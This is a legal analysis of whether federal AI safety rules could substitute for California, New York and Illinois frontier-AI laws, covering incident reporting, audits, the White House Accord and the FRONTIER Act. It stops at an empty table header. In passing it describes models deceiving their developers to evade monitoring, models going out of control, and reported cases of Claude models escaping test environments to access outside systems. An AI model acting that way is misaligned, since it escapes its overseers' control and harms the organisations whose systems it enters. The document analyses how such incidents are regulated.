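Suppose that in 2028 a large frontier developer meets every requirement of a new federal law. The law requires incident reports, 24-hour notices of imminent danger, a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit of everything the Illinois audit covers. It does not cover transparency reports, internal-use summaries, misleading statements, whistleblowers or registration with a state. All three states have designated the law, and the developer has filed valid declarations.

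In California, the developer must still:

- publish and follow a frontier AI framework;
- publish transparency reports;
- send internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its framework;
- refrain from retaliating against safety employees who report danger or violations, notify them of their rights, and run an anonymous reporting channel whose results go to officers and directors every quarter.

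In New York, it must still:

- publish and follow a framework that describes its methods in detail, and publish transparency reports;
- send internal-use summaries to the state's AI office;
- avoid the same kinds of misleading statement;
- keep its disclosure statement current and pay its share of the office's costs;
- send the office copies of its federal incident reports.

In Illinois, on the narrow reading, it must still:

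- publish transparency reports, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form;
- send internal-use summaries to the state agency;
- avoid misleading statements;
- protect whistleblowers in much the same way as in California;
- keep its disclosure statement current and pay its share of the agency's costs.

On the broad reading, the developer would have none of the Illinois duties on this list while it met the federal law. California and New York require most of the same work anyway, which narrows the practical difference between the two readings. A developer can use one transparency report for all three states, and it needs a published framework for California and New York even if Illinois no longer requires one. On either reading, it avoids a second audit in Illinois, which is the most valuable relief it gets there.

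The developer should also check its published framework before it changes how it reports incidents. If it has promised there to report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, reporting only to a federal agency would satisfy the state's reporting duty but break that promise, and the state could still seek a penalty for breaking it. The developer would need to amend the framework first.

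## How to judge whether a federal standard is equivalent

To designate a federal standard, a state agency has to check it against the conditions in that state's interoperability clause. California and New York each set two conditions, and Illinois sets three.

| Condition | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
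| The purpose of assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, and in ways substantially equivalent to the state act |
| Independent audits of risk assessment and incident reporting, substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter | No | No | Yes |

A federal standard can qualify even if it requires developers to report to a federal agency rather than to the state. All three clauses expressly allow this.

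The word "substantially" allows a federal standard to differ somewhat from state law, but the statutes don't specify how much. They also leave open whether a strict rule on one point can make up for a lax rule on another.

### The purpose of the federal standard

In California and New York, a federal standard must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". Any one of the three aims is enough, and the agency does not have to find that the standard works.

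The condition still excludes some laws. Suppose a federal consumer-safety rule required manufacturers to report within 24 hours any death that a product causes. Frontier developers might file some reports under it, but the rule would fail the condition despite its short deadline, because it would be aimed at ordinary product safety rather than at the large-scale harms that the states define as catastrophic risk.

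The Illinois General Assembly added that the federal standard must pursue its aim "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". The Illinois agency therefore has to compare methods as well as aims. The state's methods include published frameworks, risk assessments and transparency reports, so a federal law that only required incident reports would have trouble qualifying as equivalent.

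Illinois's other two conditions accept federal requirements that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, but its condition about purpose omits "or stricter than". If Congress required a federal licence for every new frontier model and had government scientists assess the risks instead of the developer, that law might protect the public better than the Illinois act does. An opponent could still argue that its methods were too different to be equivalent. The agency could reply that a law is at least equivalent if it achieves everything the Illinois methods achieve. This is the more sensible reading, though including "or stricter than" would have removed the doubt.

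### Comparing incident-reporting rules

All three states require a comparison of incident-reporting rules, which an agency can break into six elements.

| Element | What the states require | Example of a weaker federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | All four kinds of critical safety incident | Covers only incidents that kill someone |
| Start of the clock | Discovery in California; reasonable belief in Illinois; reasonable belief or a determination in New York | Starts when an investigation ends |
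| Deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 30 days |
| Contents | Date, reasons the event qualifies and a short description; the states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model | A yearly count of incidents |
| Developers covered | All frontier developers | Only those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Imminent danger | Notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours | No faster deadline for emergencies |

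When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer has good reason to believe on June 1 that an incident has occurred, and its investigation confirms this on June 10. The 72-hour period in Illinois would start on June 1, so the report would be due on June 4. If a federal rule required a report within 24 hours of confirmation, its period would be shorter, but the report would be due on June 11, a week later than in Illinois.

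In the New York State Senate's text, the reporting clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" reasonably believes that one has. A federal clock that starts at confirmation is weaker than New York's if the "or" means whichever comes first, but not if it lets developers choose. The first reading seems better, because developers who could always wait for a determination would never have to report on a reasonable belief.

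California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Even if the discovery date in the example is June 1, the state report is not due until June 16, so the federal report would arrive first. The federal rule would be slower only if the investigation took more than two weeks. An agency would have to decide whether investigations take that long often enough to matter.

New York's clause also differs from California's on the contents of reports. It compares the federal standard with subdivision three of the reporting section, which sets the deadlines, but the required contents are listed in subdivision one. Read literally, the clause leaves contents out of the comparison, whereas California's includes them because it refers to the whole section. New York's AI office would still have good reason to look at contents, since a prompt report is of little use if it doesn't describe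 what happened.

A federal rule can cover fewer developers than state law, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue or by applying only to models trained with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the states' threshold. This would do little harm if exempt developers continued to report to the state. But an exempt developer might file a declaration and argue that it complies with the federal rule, which requires nothing of it. An agency can prevent this by refusing to treat a rule as equivalent for developers that the rule does not cover.

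Emergency reporting rules should be compared on who receives the report as well as how quickly it must be made. A federal rule that required every report within 24 hours would match the states' deadline for imminent danger, but the states also require that the notice go to an authority suited to the danger. If a model is about to release chlorine at a water plant, the local emergency services can do more than a federal office that studies AI models. The federal rule would come closer to state law if it required developers to warn someone who can respond.

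Voluntary guidance has to be specific enough to compare with the state requirement. If it advises developers to report serious incidents "promptly", an agency cannot tell whether that is as strict as a deadline of 15 days or 72 hours. Guidance that gives a specific deadline can qualify even if no federal law makes developers follow it, because the clauses cover guidance that "states" standards as well as law that imposes them.

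### How other regulators judge equivalence

Federal regulators in other fields have also had to judge whether one standard is equivalent to another. Their tests do not bind the three states, but they show two ways of making the comparison.

The first is in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. Under an exception in the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, a company doesn't have to report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency "substantially similar information" within a "substantially similar timeframe". The two agencies must also have an agreement and a system for sharing the reports.

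In the rule it proposed in April 2024, CISA divided the exception into five criteria:

1. The other agency's rule requires substantially similar information.
2. Its deadline is early enough for CISA to receive the report in a substantially similar time.
3. The two agencies have an information-sharing agreement.
4. They have a mechanism for passing on the report within that time.
5. A law, regulation or contract obliges the company to file the report.

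CISA does not plan to define "substantially similar information" but would ask whether the information is "functionally equivalent", meaning that it has the same use and allows the same insights and analysis. Two forms can look quite different and still meet this test. For example, a federal AI form that asked who was using the model at the time of the incident could replace a state form that asked whether the incident involved internal use, provided officials could learn the same thing from the answer.

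CISA is much less flexible about time. A rule with a 36-hour deadline would qualify because the other agency would have another 36 hours to forward the report, but a rule with a 72-hour deadline would qualify only if CISA received the report immediately. CISA also warned that a deadline of 24 hours after confirmation could fall later than one of 72 hours after a reasonable belief, since confirmation can take days or weeks.

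A state could use CISA's approach to judge what reports must contain and when the deadline starts to run. It does not need to consider how quickly reports are forwarded. CISA wants to receive the report, whereas a standard can qualify under the state clauses even if the state receives nothing. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline can therefore match New York's even if the federal agency takes a week to share the report with anyone. The fifth criterion does not apply either, because voluntary guidance can qualify under the state clauses.

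CIRCIA also shows that an exception may achieve little when its test is demanding. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, note that CISA's proposal did not identify any existing reporting requirement that would qualify. At public meetings in June 2026, companies asked for more alignment with other rules, including those on health privacy and securities, but CISA did not commit to revisiting the test. The criteria are still proposals. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

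The second test comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates swaps in the United States. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. Many swap dealers work across borders and face two sets of rules for the same trade. The CFTC (2021) allows some of them to satisfy certain American requirements by complying with a foreign country's rules, if it first finds that those rules are comparable or would produce comparable outcomes.

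The CFTC may consider four factors:

- the scope and objectives of the foreign rules;
- whether they achieve comparable outcomes;
- whether the foreign regulator is able to supervise companies and enforce the rules;
- whether the foreign regulator has an arrangement with the CFTC for sharing information and overseeing the companies involved.

Anyone who asks for such a finding must list the differences between the two sets of rules and explain how the foreign approach still reaches a comparable result. A developer that wants a state to designate a federal standard could prepare a similar comparison.

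The legal effect closely resembles deemed compliance under the state AI laws. A dealer that follows the approved foreign rules counts as complying with the corresponding American rules, and if it breaks the foreign rules, the CFTC can act against it for violating the American ones. But the CFTC has more options than the three states appear to have. It can accept only some of a country's rules and attach conditions to fill the gaps. In a separate order, for example, it accepted the European Union's capital and financial reporting rules as comparable, subject to conditions. The state clauses do not mention conditions, and they require a federal standard to meet the whole test.

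The state clauses also omit the CFTC's factor on enforcement. A federal rule that matched California's word for word could therefore count as equivalent even if no federal official ever enforced it. California's Attorney General could sue over a breach, because a developer that fails to meet a designated standard violates state law. But the Attorney General would have to learn of the breach, which is harder if developers report only to the federal government.

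### Whether a strength can offset a weakness

CIRCIA's exception separately requires similar information and a similar timeframe, so a company cannot make up for a late report by including more detail. The CFTC's focus on outcomes leaves more room for such trade-offs.

The wording of the state clauses gives some support to each approach. They refer to standards for "critical safety incident reporting" as a single subject, which suggests that an agency should compare the two sets of rules as a whole. But the federal requirements must be equivalent to "those required" by the state, which an agency could read as meaning each state requirement individually.

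A workable compromise is to check, for each kind of incident that state law covers, whether the government would learn roughly as much, roughly as soon, under the federal rule. This test would allow small trade-offs. For example, a federal rule with a 96-hour deadline might pass in New York if it required a much fuller report, because officials would get better information after waiting one more day. The test would not allow a federal rule to omit a whole class of incidents in exchange for a shorter deadline, because officials would learn nothing about the omitted incidents.

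### Four invented federal rules

Four invented rules show how the test might work in practice:

- Rule A gives developers 15 days to report an incident and does not require audits.
- Rule B gives them 72 hours and does not require audits.
- Rule C gives them 72 hours, requires the same risk-management measures as Illinois, and requires yearly independent audits of risk assessment and incident reporting.
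- Rule D gives them 24 hours, but applies only to incidents that cause a death. It does not require audits.

All four rules aim to reduce catastrophic risk. Rules A, B and C otherwise match state law. They cover the same incidents and developers, require the same report contents, count the reporting deadline from the same moment and require a 24-hour notice of imminent danger. The results below are an analysis of the statutory text, not decisions by the states.

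| Federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 15 days, no audit | Passes | Fails: too slow | Fails: too slow, no audit |
| B: 72 hours, no audit | Passes | Passes | Fails: no audit |
| C: 72 hours, risk duties and yearly audits | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| D: 24 hours, deaths only | Fails: too few incidents | Fails: too few incidents | Fails: too few incidents, no audit |

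Rule A is identical to California's reporting rule, so it passes there. Its deadline is five times as long as New York's 72-hour deadline, which is probably a substantial difference. Adding audits to Rule A would not make it equivalent in Illinois, because Illinois has the same deadline as New York.

A federal deadline of three business days would be harder to judge. If a developer first had reason to suspect an incident at noon on a Monday, that deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline would both fall at noon on Thursday. If it first had reason at noon on a Friday, the state deadline would be Monday and the federal one Wednesday. New York could reasonably accept the federal rule because the two deadlines are often the same, or refuse it because an AI model can do a lot of damage over a weekend.

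Rule B is stricter than California's rule and as strict as New York's. It would fail in Illinois solely because it doesn't require audits. It also contains none of Illinois's other methods for managing catastrophic risk, so it would probably fail the condition about purpose too.

Suppose Congress passed Rule B and a federal agency separately required audits and safety frameworks. Together, the two might contain everything Illinois requires. The clause lets the state designate more than one federal document, which could mean that several documents can meet the conditions jointly. But each condition refers to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular, which suggests that each document must meet the conditions by itself. The second reading is closer to the text, though it would make developers follow duplicate rules just because the federal government had put its requirements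 in two documents.

Rule C passes in all three states. It is stricter than California and New York require. Its audits and risk duties do not count against it in those two states, but it could still replace only incident reporting.

Rule D has the shortest deadline of the four but is the weakest overall, because it requires a report only after someone has died. If a model helped someone release a chemical agent that seriously injured 60 people but killed nobody, all three states would require a report, but Rule D would not. Rule D also would not require one if an unsupervised model carried out a cyberattack that did $2 billion in property damage, or if a model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the last case, a report could help officials prevent a disaster.

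A regulator with the CFTC's powers might accept Rule D for fatal incidents and keep its own rule for other incidents. The state clauses do not clearly allow this, because they require the federal document itself to be equivalent to the state's reporting requirements. If a state designated Rule D anyway, a developer could argue that it had complied with state law without reporting any of the three incidents described above.

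### Illinois's audit condition

Illinois requires federal audits to be substantially equivalent to its own, or stricter. Under Illinois law, the auditor must judge compliance, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The audit report must also cover the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. A federal rule that let a consultant complete a short questionnaire would fall well short of this, but one that required a similar investigation every 13 months instead of every 12 probably would not.

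A federal law that copied Illinois's audit duty word for word might not count as equivalent. Section 17 of the Illinois act requires the federal audit to cover incident reporting, but the state audit covers only § 10, and the duty to report incidents is in § 15. The copy would come close, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents. But the auditor would have no clear duty to check whether the developer had sent each report on time. To be safe, Congress would have to require a slightly broader audit than Illinois does.

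The timing is also odd. Section 17 takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before large frontier developers need their first Illinois audit. During 2027, Illinois would have to reject a federal standard without audits even if that standard matched every duty the state was then enforcing.

The act requires no audits in 2027, but that gives a developer only a weak argument that a federal standard without audits is equivalent. Section 17 first states that the federal standard must require independent audits, then how demanding they must be. The act already describes the state audit in full, so the agency can make the comparison before the first state audit is due. Illinois also has a practical reason to wait for a standard with audits. If it designated one without them in 2027, it would have to reconsider a year later, when its own audits began.

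The better solution would be to accept a federal law that follows the state act's timetable. If Congress passed a law in 2027 with audits starting on January 1, 2028, Illinois could reasonably find that the law already "requires" audits, just as the state act does. That would be much harder to argue if the federal audits started in 2030, because developers could avoid two years of Illinois audits with nothing in their place.

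Under the clause, a guidance document can qualify only if it "requires" developers to undergo audits, but voluntary guidance does not require anything in the ordinary sense. Illinois could give meaning to both "guidance" and "requires" by accepting guidance that makes an audit a condition of meeting the standard, and rejecting guidance that only recommends audits.

### Whether equivalence preserves the weaknesses of state law

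An equivalence test only requires a federal standard to be as strong as the state law it is compared with. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 was a good first step but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. Its main objection was that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its Attorney General, so it might catch only the most flagrant violations.

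ARI also objected that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for those commitments. A company could write in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of the framework. If it found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 would not itself require the company to reduce that risk.

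ARI was writing about using SB 53 as a national law, but its criticism also applies to the interoperability clause. If Congress copied SB 53, the copy would pass California's test. California could not fail it for lacking audits, since the state does not require any.

The damage would be limited, because developers would still have to publish a framework under California law and follow it, however weak the federal version was. But neither California nor the federal government would have an independent auditor checking whether a developer had reported all its incidents. New York's clause has the same gap, although New York would reject a copy of SB 53 because of SB 53's 15-day deadline.

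ARI pointed to New York's original RAISE Act as a stronger example, because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The 2026 rewrite removed those requirements, so a federal standard can now meet New York's test for equivalence without limiting the risk a developer may take.

Illinois's audit condition answers the objection about verification. A federal copy of SB 53 would not meet this condition, because a federal standard would have to require an outside auditor to examine both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reports. The review of incident reports goes beyond the audit that Illinois's own law requires.

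The condition does not resolve the objection about minimum standards. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so the company that promised to do essentially nothing could pass that part of the audit. A federal standard with the same flaw would still be equivalent. ARI wanted a federal law to let agencies develop safety standards, hold companies to them and respond to emergencies. Such a law could satisfy all three states if it also had the necessary reporting and audit rules, but none of the clauses requires a federal standard to give agencies those powers.

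## Which federal standards could qualify

The federal government has a nearly finished cyber incident rule and a safety agreement with six AI companies, but neither would qualify in any of the three states. The best prospect is the FRONTIER Act, a bill whose text closely follows the state laws. If Congress passed it, California and New York could probably designate it. Illinois would have more trouble doing so because the bill's audit rules leave gaps.

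### The cyber incident reporting rule

CISA is completing a rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The rule's 72-hour reporting deadline is short enough for all three states.

CISA missed the deadline that Congress set for finishing its cyber incident reporting rule, and a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security disrupted the agency's schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The White House was still reviewing the final version in November.

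Finishing the CIRCIA rule would not make it eligible, because it has a different purpose. Congress passed CIRCIA to give the government a clearer view of cyberattacks on essential services, after incidents such as the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. The state clauses require a standard aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. The rule would detect some of that risk if an AI model carried out a cyberattack, but only incidentally.

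The rule also covers too few incidents. Consider three events that a developer would have to report to all three states:

- Hackers steal a frontier model's weights and use the model to injure someone. The theft would probably count as a cyber incident under CIRCIA, provided that the rule covers the developer.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody has attacked the company, so CIRCIA would probably not require a report.
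- A model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. This need not involve any attack on a computer system.

CISA's reporting form has a similar focus. In November, Mascellino reported that the agency had added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques. Those details help explain how an intruder entered a network, but are less useful in explaining why a model misled its own developer.

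It is not yet clear which companies will have to report. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) described the scope as still open in October. If the final rule covers frontier developers, it will add a federal reporting duty to their state ones, and a developer in the stolen-weights example could owe one report to CISA and three to the states.

### Federal model testing and disclosure rules

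In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By early August, the White House had a framework for evaluating models and had reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It did not publish the framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

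A state agency cannot compare a federal standard with state law if it cannot read the standard. Giving the agency a confidential copy would solve that problem, but smaller developers still would not know what the standard required, and employees would have difficulty telling whether their company had broken it.

Publishing the framework would not be enough either, unless it contained rules for reporting incidents. Government testing before a model's release can reveal that the model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but it cannot detect incidents after release, such as the theft of the model's weights.

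Guidance from CAISI, the federal centre for evaluating frontier models, has the same problem. Detailed advice on testing could count as a "guidance document" and serve the right purpose, but it would not qualify in any of the three states unless it also covered incident reporting. An agreement between CAISI and one company is even less likely to qualify, because it sets no standard for other developers. SB 3444, the rival Illinois bill, would have accepted such agreements, but the three enacted clauses do not mention them.

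Another possible source is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws directed it to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. If the standard only required companies to publish facts about their models, it would resemble the states' transparency reports and fail all three tests, however thorough it was. If it required them to report critical safety incidents, it could qualify in California and New York.

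Guidance that met California's and New York's conditions could be short. It would have to address catastrophic risk, list the four kinds of critical safety incident, and specify what a report must contain. It could give developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to warn a suitable authority of imminent danger. A federal agency could publish such guidance as a voluntary standard. To qualify in Illinois, the guidance would also have to cover risk management and make independent audits a condition of meeting the standard.

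### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The two-page document calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of controls, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

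1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should prevent models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
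4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people doing this work and receives their reports.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. In December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The table compares those commitments with the closest state requirements.

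| Commitment | Deadline | Closest state requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Internal governance, as described in the frontier AI framework |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Illinois's yearly audit, from 2028 |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | Mitigations described in the framework |
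| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | Mitigations described in the framework |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Internal governance, as described in the framework |

The January standards are internal company standards, so a state could not designate them as they stand. A company's promise to the White House to write them does not make them federal standards. A federal agency would have to adopt them or publish a standard based on them.

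#### Is the Accord a guidance document?

In federal practice, a guidance document is usually a general statement of an agency's policy or its interpretation of the law. The Accord has some of these features. The president signed and published it, and it addresses its recommendations to companies that train and deploy frontier models, a larger group than the six signatories. It does not need to be binding, since the state clauses accept voluntary guidance.

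The case against the Accord qualifying is stronger, because it is a set of promises by private companies and no agency issued it as guidance. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, at the Accord's launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. It would be odd for a state to accept an alternative to regulation as a substitute for its own regulation, though "guidance" is loose enough that an agency could try.

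#### Why it would fail anyway

Even as a guidance document, the Accord would not qualify in any of the three states because its four layers do not include reporting incidents to the government. The reports it calls for go to a committee of the company's board. If a model deceived its developer, the internal team could discover the problem, the auditor could confirm it and the board could order a fix without any public official finding out.

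The Accord's lack of incident reporting is probably the only serious obstacle in California and New York. Its controls are plainly meant to reduce catastrophic risks, so it should meet the purpose condition. A short federal document on incident reporting could meet both conditions in those states by itself.

Illinois would also object that the Accord has no published frameworks or transparency reports, which are among the state's main methods of managing risk, and that its audit commitment is much less specific than Illinois law. The companies have agreed when to hire their auditors, but not when the auditors must finish.

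The Accord could still affect developers' obligations under state law. If a large frontier developer adds an Accord commitment to its published framework, a state Attorney General can enforce the commitment. For example, suppose a company writes in its California framework that an outside auditor will test its controls every six months. If it then cancels the tests without amending the framework, it risks a penalty under California law, even though the Accord itself has none.

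The auditor that a company hires under the Accord might also carry out its first Illinois audit in 2028. The auditor would have to meet the state's rules on expertise and independence, and examine everything in § 10 of the Illinois act. The company would not have to find a second auditor, but it would still need the full Illinois audit.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Congress already has more detailed proposals.

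### The FRONTIER Act

A state cannot designate a bill until it becomes law, so the results for bills are predictions. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The leading House proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released on June 4, 2026. Roll Call reported that the draft would have required developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frontier AI frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It also dealt with AI's effects on workers and with companies sharing information about cyber threats.

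Seven weeks later, the two representatives and the same four co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill on frontier safety. The House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In practice, this bill has replaced the June draft as the text to compare with state law.

#### Incident reporting

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as the states. Reports under the bill would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The table compares the bill's incident-reporting rules with those of the states.

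| Element | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft | Only if someone dies or is injured | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if someone dies or is injured | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Deception of the developer | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
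| Imminent danger | A suitable authority within 24 hours | A law enforcement agency within 24 hours |
| Developers covered | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |

The federal list is therefore broader than the states' lists. Suppose a hacker copies a model's weights and the developer shuts down the intrusion before anyone misuses them. The FRONTIER Act would require a report, but the state laws would not, because nobody was hurt.

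Unlike the state laws, the bill would require developers to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, but it doesn't define "loss of control". Mascellino reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A developer could argue that the model in such a case is still under control if staff can shut it down. Commerce would need to explain the term before developers could be sure when to report.

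Only the emergency notice requirement might be weaker. The bill requires developers to warn a law enforcement agency, while the states also allow them to warn a public safety agency. This difference is small because the police can call the fire service, so it should not prevent designation.

The contents of the reports also match closely. Developers would have to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and Commerce could ask for more. The bill would therefore probably meet California's and New York's conditions as written, and it would also meet Illinois's condition on incident reporting.

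A state might have to wait for Commerce before relying on the new system. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set up the reporting mechanism that developers would have to use. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the deadline would be August 28. A developer that stopped reporting to the states before then could have nowhere to send its federal reports.

#### Audits in Illinois

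The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly independent audit, with almost the same rules as Illinois on the auditor's expertise, independence and access, and on publishing the results. Three differences could still make it harder for the Act to qualify.

The most direct mismatch is that Illinois wants federal audits to cover incident reporting, but the federal auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its frontier AI framework. If a company's framework promised only to "investigate incidents promptly", the auditor could approve the company without checking whether it had reported incidents to the Commerce Department on time.

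Commerce could probably close this gap without an amendment to the bill. The Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for frameworks, including for how they handle incidents. If those requirements made every developer promise in its framework to report incidents within 72 hours, an audit of the framework would have to check the reports too. Illinois would then have good grounds to find the audits equivalent.

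A harder problem is that Illinois and the federal bill use different tests for which companies need an audit. Illinois's threshold is $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The federal bill covers frontier developers that, over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

| Hypothetical frontier developer | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit |
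|---|---|---|
| AI start-up: $60 million in revenue, $2 billion in AI spending | No | Yes |
| Part of an industrial group: $40 billion in revenue, $600 million in AI spending | Yes | No |
| Established AI company: $20 billion in revenue, $30 billion in AI spending | Yes | Yes |

(For simplicity, each revenue figure applies to both the calendar year and the 36-month period.)

If Illinois designated the federal law without limits, the industrial group could claim to meet it without undergoing any audit. The June draft would have avoided this dispute because it used the states' revenue test.

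The audits might also start late. The bill would give existing large developers a year from enactment to hire an auditor. If it were enacted on March 1, 2027, the deadline would be March 1, 2028, two months after Illinois's audit duty begins. Illinois could reasonably overlook that delay. But if Congress waited until December 2027, developers might go almost a year without either audit.

Illinois could reasonably designate the FRONTIER Act if Commerce wrote suitable framework rules and the state limited the designation to developers subject to a federal audit. Without both, the result is uncertain. The remaining condition, that the federal law reduce catastrophic risk in ways equivalent to the Illinois act, should be easier to meet. The bill uses nearly all of Illinois's methods, including published frameworks, transparency reports and a summary of internal-use risk every three months. The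 main omission is whistleblower protection, which does not appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

#### Where the bill goes beyond state law

The federal bill also addresses much of ARI's criticism that SB 53 lets companies set their own minimum, because Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess them at least every six months.

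These verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether it keeps its promises. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A company that kept a promise to do nothing about a serious risk could therefore fail. The comparison would require a lot of judgment, since experts may disagree about the chance of a catastrophe and the value of a new model.

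According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with possible renewal. No state clause requires this power, but it would not count against the bill in California or New York. In Illinois, it would add to the state's existing methods, so it should not make the bill's approach less equivalent.

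A state Attorney General could still learn of incidents by opting in to receive the reports that developers send to Commerce, and could sue over violations of the federal reporting rules. Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation. Unlike the state fines, they would apply to frontier developers of any size.

The bill could become weaker after a state had designated it, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If Commerce raised the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^26 would no longer have to report anything under federal law, but it would still be a frontier developer under state law. The change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, so a state would have at least that long to reconsider its designation.

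The bill would also displace some state requirements, so developers might never need a designation for those duties.

### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms from Reuters reporting by Courtney Rozen. AI developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

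These powers could prevent more harm than incident reports, which often come after something has gone wrong, but they would not satisfy the state clauses by themselves. If officials tested and approved a model, then failed to learn that it had deceived its developer, the federal law would have a stronger check before release than California's but would lack the reporting duty California requires.

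If the senators added a 72-hour reporting rule covering all four kinds of incident, California and New York could probably designate the law. But Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, and a reporting rule limited to those would miss cyberattacks and most cases of deception or loss of control.

Illinois would also require independent audits. Government tests might be more rigorous than a private audit, but they would examine the model before release, whereas the Illinois audits must cover the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. The state would also have to decide whether a duty of care and a power to block releases are "substantially equivalent" to its own methods. Equivalence would be easier to argue if the federal law also required published frameworks.

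### Likely results

The table gives the likely result for each candidate as of December 2026. The results for the bills apply if Congress passes them in their current or reported form.

| Candidate | Status | Incident reporting | Audits | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
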